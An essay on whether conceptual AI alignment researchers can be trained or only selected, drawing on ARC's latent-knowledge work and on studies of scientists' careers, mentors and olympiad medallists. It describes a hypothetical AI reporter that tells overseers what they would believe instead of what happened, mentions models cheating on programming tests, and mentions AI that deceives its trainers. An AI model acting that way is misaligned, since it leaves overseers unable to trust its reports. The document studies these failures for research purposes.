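# Can strong conceptual alignment researchers be trained, or only found?

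## What conceptual alignment research is and which abilities it calls for

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want and keep doing it once they understand more than the people who check their work. It is hard because training rewards whatever looks good to the person or program scoring it, so a system can learn to produce results that look good but aren't.

Alignment researchers use experiments on AI models, mathematics, and plain argument. Conceptual alignment research advances mainly by argument, such as proposing a definition, describing how a plan could fail, or deciding which question to ask next. Some people who run and fund training programs for alignment researchers think a program can teach people to do this work well. Others think it depends on a rare aptitude and that a program can only find the people who have it. Part of the disagreement is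 about what the work consists of.

### Three ways to check a claim

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, sorts research by how people could check whether its claims are right.

Alignment researchers can sometimes test a claim by running experiments on AI systems, and this kind of work is called empirical research. Suppose a team claims that a new training method makes a language model cheat less on programming tests. Another team can train a model the same way and count how often it cheats. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed to run experiments, because they can read and alter every number inside the system they study, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

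In other work, the check is formal: a mathematician who claims a theorem about idealised agents publishes a proof, and other mathematicians go through it. People have a decent record at this. But Carlsmith adds that in alignment the main contribution is usually the claim that some piece of formalism has captured something important, and no proof can show that it has.

Conceptual research is alignment research whose claims people judge mainly by thinking and arguing about them, because neither experiment nor proof settles them yet. Carlsmith's examples include early proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check, descriptions of threats that nobody could study at the time, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe to use. Conceptual research and mathematical work on alignment together make up theory.

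People work this way partly because the systems they worry about do not exist yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for instance, describes most language models of its time as pretty well aligned and focuses on the difficulty still to come.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under this definition because astronomers could compare its predictions with the orbit of Mercury. The word "yet" in the definition also matters, because some arguments about AI systems that deceive their trainers were once pure speculation, and experimenters can now test parts of them.

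A critic objected that this draws the line in the wrong place, since ordinary science is full of conceptual work. The critic had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, roughly 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds, and suspected that one experiment had not measured what the experimenters thought it had. More measurements alone would not have led to that suspicion. Carlsmith agreed that the suspicion required conceptual thinking, but replied that a laboratory could then probably check it. Another commenter wanted to drop the categories and speak only of progress that is easy or hard to verify. This commenter argued that in biology or geology, people with good judgement see the answer early on thin evidence, then gather better evidence until everyone else accepts it. In philosophy they have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive.

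Neither students of conceptual research nor their teachers can look up the right answers, which makes it harder to train researchers.

### The latent-knowledge problem, round by round

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a problem and work through many failed attempts to solve it, so the report shows how conceptual alignment research is done as well as what it produces. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation.

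In one thought experiment, an AI system runs a vault that holds a diamond and is full of machinery too complicated for a person to operate. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions and computes what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they would rate highly. But some actions lead to excellent footage even though the diamond is gone, because there is a convincing fake on the pedestal or the camera shows a false picture. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent that something happened to the camera. The information is therefore somewhere inside the system, but the people watching cannot see it. The problem is how to train the system to report it.

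ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. EleutherAI, a research group, took up the problem, and its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the more general worry that people have no sure way to read the beliefs of the models they train, and so may be unable to recover information that a model has and they lack.

ARC works on this by playing a game called builder-breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says what a well-behaved system would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a badly behaved system that the method could produce instead. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

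The breaker's story has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. The failure in it has to be blatant, meaning that the system understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. "Is the diamond in the room?" is a good question because nobody needs a theory of knowledge to see that "yes" is false when the diamond is gone.

The obvious first proposal is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The builder trains it on easy cases, where people can be certain what happened, and hopes that it will stay honest on hard ones. To show how this could fail, the breaker supposes that predictor and human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's may have one for what occupies each point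 in space. The builder hopes for a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into the human's. But training could equally yield one that looks only at the footage and the actions and reports what a person would conclude from them. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator. Both give the same answer on every easy case, so the training data provide no reason to expect the honest one. If the human labellers ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

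So the builder changes who does the labelling. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. This is an improvement, but it still fails, because the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a tireless human checking all hundred weaknesses. That reporter does perfectly in training and goes wrong only later, when the AI system finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

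In that case, the builder proposes having AI assistants help people do science until human understanding catches up with the predictor's. There are many doubts about whether such assistants would be safe, but ARC deliberately sets them aside to see whether the plan would work if they were. The breaker replies that nothing guarantees human-style science can reach the same knowledge with similar resources. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Since ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more resources than ordinary training, some of what the predictor knows may stay out of reach.

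The builder next proposes skipping the science and searching directly for the change to the human's network that gives the best predictions. The breaker points out that the best network might have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it would predict the footage very well but could no longer say whether the diamond was there.

These proposals were all attempts to fix the data. Another approach is to penalise the dishonest reporter for how it is built. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary, so perhaps a penalty on complexity would favour the translator. Training would then minimise E + λR, where E is the reporter's error on the training questions, R is its complexity, and λ is the weight on complexity. Both reporters have the same E, so training would favour the one with the smaller R. But the translator's R can grow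 with the predictor's network, with no obvious upper limit, while the simulator's R depends only on the human's network, which stays the same size. Once the predictor is large enough, the simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours it instead.

A later proposal penalises reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation. It assumes that the footage comes last, so an honest reporter could answer earlier, from the facts that the footage depends on. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before it is settled what will happen to the diamond. The penalty could therefore lead a reporter to answer based on what people will believe, because that is available at an earlier stage.

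Some proposals fared better. Penalising computing time, for instance, met only a weak counterexample, and the proposal was left open. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. An index of posts on *eliciting latent knowledge* includes one from as late as May 2025 about obstacles in ARC's agenda.

None of this work involved training a model. The authors say they share the common worry that theory has poor feedback loops, and they offer the game as a remedy because it lets them test many methods on paper in the time it would take to try one in practice. That seems fair up to a point, since a proposal that fails on paper for a clear reason is a kind of result. But people decide whether the breaker has won, and people also chose to study the worst case. One alignment researcher has complained that objections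 of this type have made people abandon approaches too early, since a counterexample to one method doesn't prove that no combination of methods would work.

### What the work asks of a person

Those rounds took several different abilities, and teaching could not improve them all equally well. Some are knowledge, which a person can get from a book, and some are procedures, which take practice and correction. Others are dispositions, meaning what someone tends to do when the work is going badly, and a course of a few months may not change those much. All of these abilities depend on general intelligence, or g, the common factor that psychologists find behind performance on many kinds of mental test, and few people expect a research program to raise it.

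Technical background is the requirement that is most clearly a matter of knowledge. To follow the vault example, a reader needs basic probability, an idea of how neural networks learn, and some sense of how much computation a task takes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher prominent in the dispute over training, thinks researchers need much more. In his view, people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools, so knowing a wide range of tools matters even if the finished argument uses hardly any of them. He also thinks that people could in principle learn the large majority of these tools on their own, and that motivation is the main obstacle for those who try.

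The builder's job is to generate their own ideas, and this ability is harder to classify. Part of it looks procedural. A builder can ask what assumption the last counterexample relied on and remove it, as several of ARC's revisions seem to do. Moving from fixing the data to penalising the reporter was a bigger step because it required seeing that a whole family of proposals shared one defect. Textbook exercises may be poor preparation for such steps. One aspiring researcher remarked that they have a "meant-to-be-solved" flavour, and that a person can be very good at them but bad at new problems. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes Refine, a three-month incubator that treated originality as partly a matter of selection. It looked for "relentlessly resourceful" applicants with access to unusual ideas, then had them spend ten weeks proposing, discussing and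 writing up ideas. It also avoided pairing them with specialists, on the theory that newcomers who learn the field from an established researcher inherit that researcher's way of seeing the problem. If that is right, some teaching makes people worse at generating their own ideas.

Of these abilities, attacking one's own ideas comes closest to a procedure that people can practise. The breaker's moves can be written down, and a beginner can try them on somebody else's proposal the same afternoon. Using them on one's own proposal also requires a willingness to let it fail, which is a disposition. Someone attached to the idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed computer may know the moves well and concede every particular objection, then quietly assume that the AI cannot be all that capable, which makes the objections go away. A colleague who plays breaker can partly make up for a lack of this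 willingness.

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. The ARC report shows it throughout, mostly in what it leaves out. ARC set aside the definition of agency, the complexity of human values and the theory of rational decision, which other theorists had worked on for years, and bet that a concrete case about a diamond would raise whatever mattered in those topics. ARC also bet on one sub-problem, the mismatch between the machine's concepts and the human's, while admitting that it could not say whether this made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

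Taste seems to combine knowledge of what has failed before with judgement that people pick up from many cases but can't state as rules. An experimenter's taste gets corrected every few weeks, when a promising idea produces nothing, but a conceptual researcher's may go uncorrected for years, and the people available to judge it disagree. One commenter observed that published lists of the field's core problems all differ, and that Christiano once answered Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the field, with a list of 27 disagreements. People call alignment pre-paradigmatic because the field has not agreed on its problems, its concepts or its standards of success. A student can certainly absorb a mentor's taste, but that taste may not be good.

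Choosing a hard problem and staying with it is a disposition, and a researcher's environment discourages it. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on the latent-knowledge problem, learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He gets small results he can show people, feels he is making progress, and stays. Wentworth grants that the easy problem could turn out to be the right one, but the field retains people who work on it whether or not it is.

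His critics doubt this lesson because persistence does harm when the problem is the wrong one. One of them guesses that alignment researchers have lost as much by clinging to unproductive agendas as by drifting towards easy ones. Persistence is valuable when a researcher has the taste to choose good problems, but otherwise it mostly wastes years.

Conceptual alignment research also calls for the ability to work for long periods without feedback. A commenter who writes as aysja gives the example of Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the theory and nearly gave up more than once. This ability is also a disposition, a tolerance for being confused and having nothing to show. But Einstein was less isolated than the example suggests. Another commenter replied that he sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200 over his life,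 though nobody in the discussion knew how many were about physics. A researcher can go years without a result and still have people to talk to, and institutions can provide those conversations. Conjecture reported in 2022 that newcomers got almost no feedback on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and had to rely on knowing established researchers, but most didn't know any.

Funding matters too. Funders find it easier to support legible work, which outsiders can recognise and assess, and a six-month grant leaves researchers little time to be confused about a problem. One junior researcher wrote that they would have stopped churning out papers sooner if their short grants hadn't required visible progress. Some people who seem to lack a trait needed for conceptual research may instead lack secure funding.

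### How much mathematics, and how much intelligence?

The people who do this work disagree about its entry requirements. In the Conjecture essay, Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, lists candidates' beliefs that he considers mistaken. They think they must know all the earlier literature, when a few key ideas would do. They also think they must master mathematics and philosophy, though a lot of good conceptual work uses only the basics of either, and that they need a background in machine learning, when they could learn the relevant part as they go. Elsewhere he mentions mentoring three people who could think well about alignment but whom he had to talk out of believing that they first needed advanced mathematics. He blames this belief on the prestige of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation known for its work in logic and decision theory, and says that its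 best contributions were its less formal ones.

Wentworth, by contrast, prefers recruits with the training of a physics postdoc. Aysja disagreed, and their exchange is the closest the field has to a direct argument about talent. Aysja argued that the hard parts of alignment call for creativity, independence, unusual care about what one believes and why, and a nearly obsessive drive, rather than the raw intelligence that difficult problems usually reward. In Aysja's view, people with all of these traits are rare, but they need not be geniuses.

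Another participant wanted this to be true and distrusted it partly for that reason. Everyone they had seen produce promising work of this kind was also clearly quite smart. They also argued that the case from great scientists is based only on people who succeeded, when many others may have been just as obsessed, but with the wrong thing, and been forgotten. They still thought it plausible that the listed traits would be enough for someone of moderate gifts, but doubted that anyone could deliberately cultivate the obsession.

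In his reply, Wentworth called raw intelligence necessary, but said he had named physicists mainly because they know so many tools of applied mathematics. He thought the main requirement was broad technical knowledge. This surprised at least one reader, who had assumed he valued the tacit skills people acquire in a doctorate.

The two sides are closer on intelligence than they appear, since aysja also lists being "smart enough" without saying how smart that is. Shimi and Wentworth are further apart, partly because they are answering different questions. Shimi is describing how much mathematics a good piece of conceptual work contains, while Wentworth is describing what its author needed in order to think of it. The vault example fits both descriptions, because a patient reader can follow it with very little mathematics, but it may have taken much more to invent. None of them offers more than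 personal observation and a few famous names, and none considers people who had the same traits and failed.

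## What "trained" and "found" can mean, and how studies of scientists tell them apart

Economists and network scientists have followed thousands of physicists, chemists and mathematicians through whole careers, and some of their studies can partly separate what a teacher added from what the student brought. But it isn't obvious which claim such a study should test, because people who say that strong researchers are "trained" or "found" may mean any of four things. (A strong researcher is someone who finds or reframes problems and has ideas that others build on, and does more than carry out an existing agenda.)

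- The teachability claim: most able entrants, such as good technical graduates who want to do this work, can learn to do it well.
- The threshold claim: teaching works, but only for people above some level of aptitude, meaning what a person brings to training that training changes little.
- The transfer claim: the skill takes years to acquire and people acquire it best in another discipline, so alignment organisations should recruit those who already have it.
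- The rarity claim: the skill is rare and no known training produces it, so organisations can only look for the people who have it.

The teachability and threshold claims differ only in how high the bar is. If nine applicants in ten clear it, the two claims are effectively the same. If one in a thousand does, the threshold claim is close to the rarity claim in practice, except that the one person still needs a teacher. The transfer claim is easy to confuse with the rarity claim because people who hold either one expect a three-month alignment course to achieve very little. But those who hold the transfer claim think that training works. Wentworth's preference for recruits with a physicist's training is a version of the transfer claim. The rarity claim covers only known training, so a new, better course could refute it.

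### Three people who fit more than one claim

Suppose a physicist joins an alignment group and makes real progress within weeks. Someone who thinks strong researchers are rare will say that the group found one. But the physicist has spent perhaps ten years learning to do research, so the transfer claim explains the case at least as well. To tell which explanation is right, it would help to compare the physicist with people who were equally gifted at twenty but never went into physics. If they also make progress on alignment within weeks, the years in physics probably weren't the cause.

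If a graduate joins the same group and first produces good work after five years, that looks like a success for teaching, but it supports the teachability claim only if most graduates would do so within five years, which one case can't show. The case is some evidence against the rarity claim, though its supporters can reply that the graduate always had the ability and took five years to find the right problem. It supports the part of the transfer claim that says the skill takes years to develop, but counts against the part that says people should acquire it elsewhere. A program that assesses participants after six months would record this graduate as a failure, whichever claim is true.

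The last case is a gifted person who lives far from any alignment group, has never applied to a program, and has gone unnoticed. All four claims allow for such people. They matter because "rare" usually means rare among the people program directors have met. If this person does strong work as soon as someone discovers them, they already had the skill. If they first need three years with a good mentor, someone both found and trained them, which the usual wording of the question doesn't allow for.

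### Counting what a program adds

A single case can fit several claims, so the evidence has to come from groups. In an invented example, a program admits 30 people and 5 become strong researchers, 3 of whom would have done so anyway. Those 3 are the selection effect, the part of the program's results that comes from whom it admitted. The other 2 are the apparent training effect, the difference the program made compared with what the same people would have become without it.

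The gain may be luck, because the number would vary even if the program taught nobody anything. If each of the 30 independently has a 10% chance, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically scatter around the average, is √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.6. A useless program would turn out 5 or more strong researchers about 18% of the time, so one cohort can't show whether the program works. Three cohorts with the same success rate would be harder to put down to luck, because they would produce 15 strong researchers where a useless program would average 9, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

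The other problem is that nobody knows whether the 10% is right, and running more cohorts wouldn't settle it. If the admissions staff choose well, the true figure might be 17%, and the whole gain would come from selection. To separate the effect of teaching from the effect of selection, a director has to know what happened to similar people who did not attend.

The training effect includes more than teaching. A program that pays someone a stipend and introduces them to an employer may keep them in alignment when they would otherwise have worked for a bank. That counts toward the training effect even if they learned nothing. The studies of scientists have the same ambiguity, since a famous supervisor gives a student both instruction and a letter of recommendation.

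One way to find similar people is to look just above and just below a cut-off. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares scientists who narrowly won a major American research grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. The two groups had been about equally good, so later differences should mostly reflect the grant. The paper also matches 453 winners with 475 near misses on earlier highly cited papers, institution and other features. Over the next ten years, the near misses were more likely to publish a highly cited paper, 16.4% against 14.0%. Some of that gap could arise if the weaker near misses gave up research and the stronger ones stayed. Still, if the paper had compared all winners with all losers, it would have been easy to mistake differences that existed beforehand for effects of the grant.

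### Differences that last a whole career

The best-known evidence for a lasting personal factor in research comes from *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016). They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Among the most successful physicists, average impact rose over the years, but the rise looked the same when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's papers, so the physicists' growing output was enough to explain it.

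That could suggest that impact is pure luck. The researchers tested this with a model in which every paper by every physicist draws its impact from the same distribution, so that physicists differ only in how much they publish. The model failed, because some people's papers did consistently better than others'. They replaced it with

c = Q × p

where c is a paper's citations after ten years, p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everybody, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p came out at 0.93 and that of Q at 0.21. Differences between physicists thus account for a bit under a fifth of the variation from one paper to another, and luck for the rest. Over a career the luck averages out and Q does not. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 30 citations,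 while one with a Q of 10 can expect about 250.

Q also hardly changes over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each, and in 95% of cases the difference was no bigger than chance would produce. If practice kept making physicists better at choosing and developing problems for decades, Q should rise, so this is some evidence that it doesn't.

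It is much weaker evidence that Q is inborn. Physicists usually publish their first papers after years of training, and Sinatra and colleagues could not find out where Q comes from. They list education, institution and gender among the things it may depend on. Q would be stable whether it came from an inherited gift or from a doctorate that permanently improved its students. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, probably including many people whom training had failed.

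Other researchers have questioned whether Q measures ability at all. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact (2021)* starts from an older model in which a scientist who writes a paper picks a few earlier papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations then collect more, regardless of merit. That model doesn't fit the findings about physicists, but the critique presents an upgraded version that could produce them without any difference in talent. *Success and luck in creative careers (2019)* refitted the Q model and got results for scientists consistent with the original ones. This makes the pattern more credible but doesn't settle its cause, since two models can fit the same citations.

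A stable average can also hide good and bad periods. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers (2017)* notes that the Q model describes how scientists differ from one another and was not built to capture how one scientist's impact changes over time.

### When the professors disappeared

The strongest evidence that training matters comes from Nazi Germany's dismissal of professors. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most professors belonged. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to study how good professors affect their doctoral students.

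Ordinary comparisons between departments can't easily separate the effect of training from students' ability, because the best students go to the best departments. The Nazi dismissals changed the departments for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, about 18%, in 1933 and 1934. Those professors had written nearly half of the profession's output in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Hamburg lost none of its 8.

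Waldinger collected data on the careers of all 690 people recorded as earning a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' earlier work. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. This removes the effect of any fixed advantage Göttingen had. The comparison is fair as long as both groups of departments were on similar paths before 1933, which Waldinger reports checking.

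Raising faculty quality by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average was 24%) and of later becoming a full professor by 10 points (the average was 19%). It also added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of about 11. Only about 8% of mathematics students took a doctorate, so the professors made a large difference even within a select group. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students of highly cited supervisors suffered most from the dismissals.

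These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the rarity claim, at least for mathematics. They are consistent with the teachability claim, the threshold claim, and the part of the transfer claim that says people learn research over years in an established discipline. We can't use them to choose among these claims, because Waldinger had no measure of the students' aptitude and no one tested how ordinary students would do at Göttingen.

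The main weakness is that "faculty quality" combines several things. A student who lost a famous supervisor lost instruction, but also conversation, contacts abroad, and a recommendation that could get them a job. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis is also disruptive, and may do more harm than having a weaker one from the start. German students often moved between universities, so some of the best may have left the departments that lost faculty, which would make the loss of teaching look more harmful than it was.

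Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, examined whether the dismissals hurt the professors who stayed. It found that the quality of their local colleagues did not affect their productivity, although the quality of their co-authors did. Together with the stable Q of American physics, this fits a skill that develops during apprenticeship and changes little afterwards. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two findings come from different countries and periods and use different measures. If skill does develop this way, that favours spending money on people early, and a short course is unlikely to change established scientists much.

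### Mentors who had not yet won their prizes

Waldinger could show that good professors matter, but not what they pass on to students. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to isolate one thing mentors might pass on, the skill of producing celebrated research. They had records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, covering 1960 to 2017.

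The researchers grouped mentors who were similar on eleven points, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. The researchers counted only students who had graduated before the prize, and in a stricter test, at least ten years before it. Students choosing a supervisor could see that the mentors had similar records but couldn't know which would become famous. If mentors with similar records attract similar students, later differences between the students should come from the mentor.

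In the raw figures, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Once the researchers controlled for factors such as the student's own citations and co-authors, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. It isn't clear which pair is closer to the truth. The controls remove some differences between the students, but a good mentor may well improve a student's citations and introduce them to co-authors, in which case the controls also remove part of the mentor's effect.

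Some checks suggest that the two groups of students started out equal. Nearly the same share of each group got first jobs at universities of each rank, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference. For about ten years the students of future prizewinners were cited less, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the others, and then overtook them. If the mentors were passing on something useful, it took about a decade to show in the students' citations. A program that judged its participants after two or three years could have concluded that the future prizewinners were the worse mentors.

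The students did best when they worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that students benefit most from breaking away from their mentor and choosing their own direction, which would fit Refine's decision not to pair newcomers with specialists. But the successful students may have already been independent when they arrived, and succeeded for that reason. A second mentor may also help. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites a 2018 analysis of almost 19,000 researchers in which postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than doctoral mentors, mainly because trainees combined the ideas of both.

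The study's central assumption is open to doubt because the mentors looked alike in the databases, but students choose supervisors by talking to them. A perceptive student might notice a chemist's unusually good judgement years before any committee does, and perceptive students may succeed whoever mentors them. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that students can't be assigned to mentors at random to solve it, because a bad assignment could damage a career.

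Prizes are also a doubtful measure. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research finding that prizes stayed within narrow networks of trainers and trainees, and that a small group of scientists won more and more of them. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* reports that Nobel laureates have unusually many laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants. Good training would produce this pattern, but so would favouritism or talented people seeking each other out. In the data on mentors, about three quarters of the advantage in getting into the National Academy came through the student first winning a prize, so any bias in prizes also affects Academy membership as a measure.

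### Early promise and what becomes of it

The studies so far begin with people who had already entered research. To learn about aptitude, it is better to measure it before training starts and to include people who never went into research. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) did this in *Invisible Geniuses* with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems for up to 42 points. They traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

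Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, as people with doctorates from top-ten departments.

Scores still predicted success in this sample, even though everyone in it was far above any bar a research program would be likely to set. If the threshold claim were right and people only had to be "smart enough", as aysja puts it, scores should stop predicting success somewhere above the bar. In mathematics, then, more of whatever the contest measures seems to keep helping. But a high score may also bring opportunities, so ability needn't explain all of the link between scores and success. Agarwal and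 Gaule use "talent" for a teenager's capacity to solve problems, and say it may be innate, practised or both.

A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), reports that medallists of the international science olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, go on to win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes. That is a remarkable share for a test taken at school, but anyone who relied on medals to find great scientists would miss most of them and pick many people who never become one. Even among gold medallists in mathematics, only about 3 in 100 win a major prize.

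*Invisible Geniuses* also has evidence about gifted people who go unnoticed. Participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than participants from rich countries with the same score. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, so early promise was not enough. The gap doesn't show that they had worse teachers, because some may have preferred or needed a better-paid career, and others may have trained harder for the contest, so their scores overstated their ability. These participants had at least been noticed, and there are probably many others who never entered the contest, since rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the participants.

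The evidence so far is correlational. Agarwal and Gaule (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*. National olympiad organisations nominated 620 students from 44 countries, who typically ranked in the top 20 of their national competitions. The researchers randomly gave some of them an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and gave the others an equivalent e-book and a study plan. This removes the selection effect, because chance alone decided who got the course.

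Students offered a place on the course scored a modest 0.16 standard deviations higher on the final exam. But about half of them barely took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. The offer increased active participation by about one month on average. Dividing the gain by this increase gives roughly 0.15 standard deviations per month of active participation, or 0.66 over the full course of about four and a half months. The 0.66 figure assumes that every month adds the same amount, and it applies only to students who take part because they are offered a place.

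Training therefore worked on people already near the top, which is evidence against the idea that such people only need to be found. It also worked better for those who were stronger at the start, so in this case the largest gains required both aptitude and teaching. The researchers could not predict who would persist. Test scores, age, parents' education and everything else they had measured explained less than a tenth of the variation in engagement. If persistence is a disposition that people bring with them, admissions tests may well miss this part of aptitude.

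About 40% of the students did not take the final exam, and the researchers scored them as zero. The result held under most other assumptions about the missing scores, but became marginally insignificant when they assumed that the absent students would have done well. The more serious limitation is that the exam tested combinatorics, the topic of the course. Among the 39 students who later reached the international olympiad, those who had taken the course did better on the combinatorics problems but no better on the rest, so there was no sign that it had made them better mathematicians in general.

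### What carries over to a field without agreed standards

All of these studies judged success by measures the discipline already had, which were citations, prizes, professorships or marks. Conceptual alignment research has few such measures. The field is pre-paradigmatic, so citations within a small group who share an approach may mostly measure who belongs to the group. The field is also very young. Sinatra and colleagues counted a paper's citations after ten years, which for ARC's report on latent knowledge would mean waiting until 2031. They also needed about 20 papers from a scientist to estimate Q to within 10%, and a conceptual researcher may not produce that many comparable pieces of work in a decade.

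The lack of a measure also affects training. A doctoral student in Göttingen could learn from Hilbert partly because both could recognise a valid proof, so the student found out quickly when an argument failed. A student of conceptual alignment gets a mentor's opinion, and another good mentor may hold the opposite one. Waldinger's effect may therefore overstate what to expect in conceptual work, though it should be closer for the mathematical side of alignment theory. Ma and colleagues could identify unusually skilled mentors only because a committee later gave those mentors a prize, whereas people who run alignment programs have to pick mentors now, without a prize to guide them.

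The evidence on aptitude has a similar gap. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a student can find in a few hours, and Agarwal and Gaule point out that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, which the contest doesn't test. Conceptual alignment depends most on these parts of research. Olympiad scores predict success in mathematics well enough that general problem-solving ability is unlikely to be irrelevant to alignment. But success in mathematics, even a Fields Medal, doesn't show how much that ability matters in alignment compared with taste or a tolerance for confusion.

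Alignment organisations can more safely borrow the method. A program could follow the last few people it admitted and the first few it turned down, and some years later ask judges who don't know who was admitted to rate their work. But this would take a large sample. Suppose the program raises the share of strong researchers from 10% to 17%, as in the invented example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need to follow about 400 people it admitted and 400 it turned down. A program with 30 places a year would take more than thirteen years to admit that many, even if every person admitted were a borderline case.

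## The argument that strong conceptual researchers can only be found

Some of the people who doubt that training works have spent years on alignment and have tried to bring others into it. Their experience suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Very few people have made progress on the hardest problems, though many have tried.
2. Those few have something that a course can't supply.
3. Attempts to supply it have failed.
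4. So the field should put its effort into finding people who already have it.

Three alignment researchers have made most of this case, though none sets it out step by step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists about forty reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. In December 2024 Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has tried to solve alignment for about a decade, gave his view in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). All three think the field has achieved very little on the problems that matter most, but they disagree about what its researchers lack, and so about whom to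 look for.

### Has progress been so rare?

Yudkowsky counts hardly anyone but himself as a core alignment researcher. He says that reading his list and agreeing with it cannot make someone one, because a core researcher must be able to write such a list from scratch, unprompted. By 2022 he had worked on the danger for 21 years, and others had known about it for at least seven. He had been busy with other things for about five years, and nobody else wrote the list in that time, which he took as evidence that nobody else could. He allowed that someone might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though he didn't expect that to be true.

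But people who could write such a list may not do so, because they expect Yudkowsky to do it or think that half of his list is wrong. He partly anticipates this objection, since he is sure that his list contains mistakes and says that finding and fixing them takes the same ability as writing it. If so, Christiano's 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky should count as evidence of that ability, unless Christiano is wrong, and the field has no neutral judge to decide whether he is.

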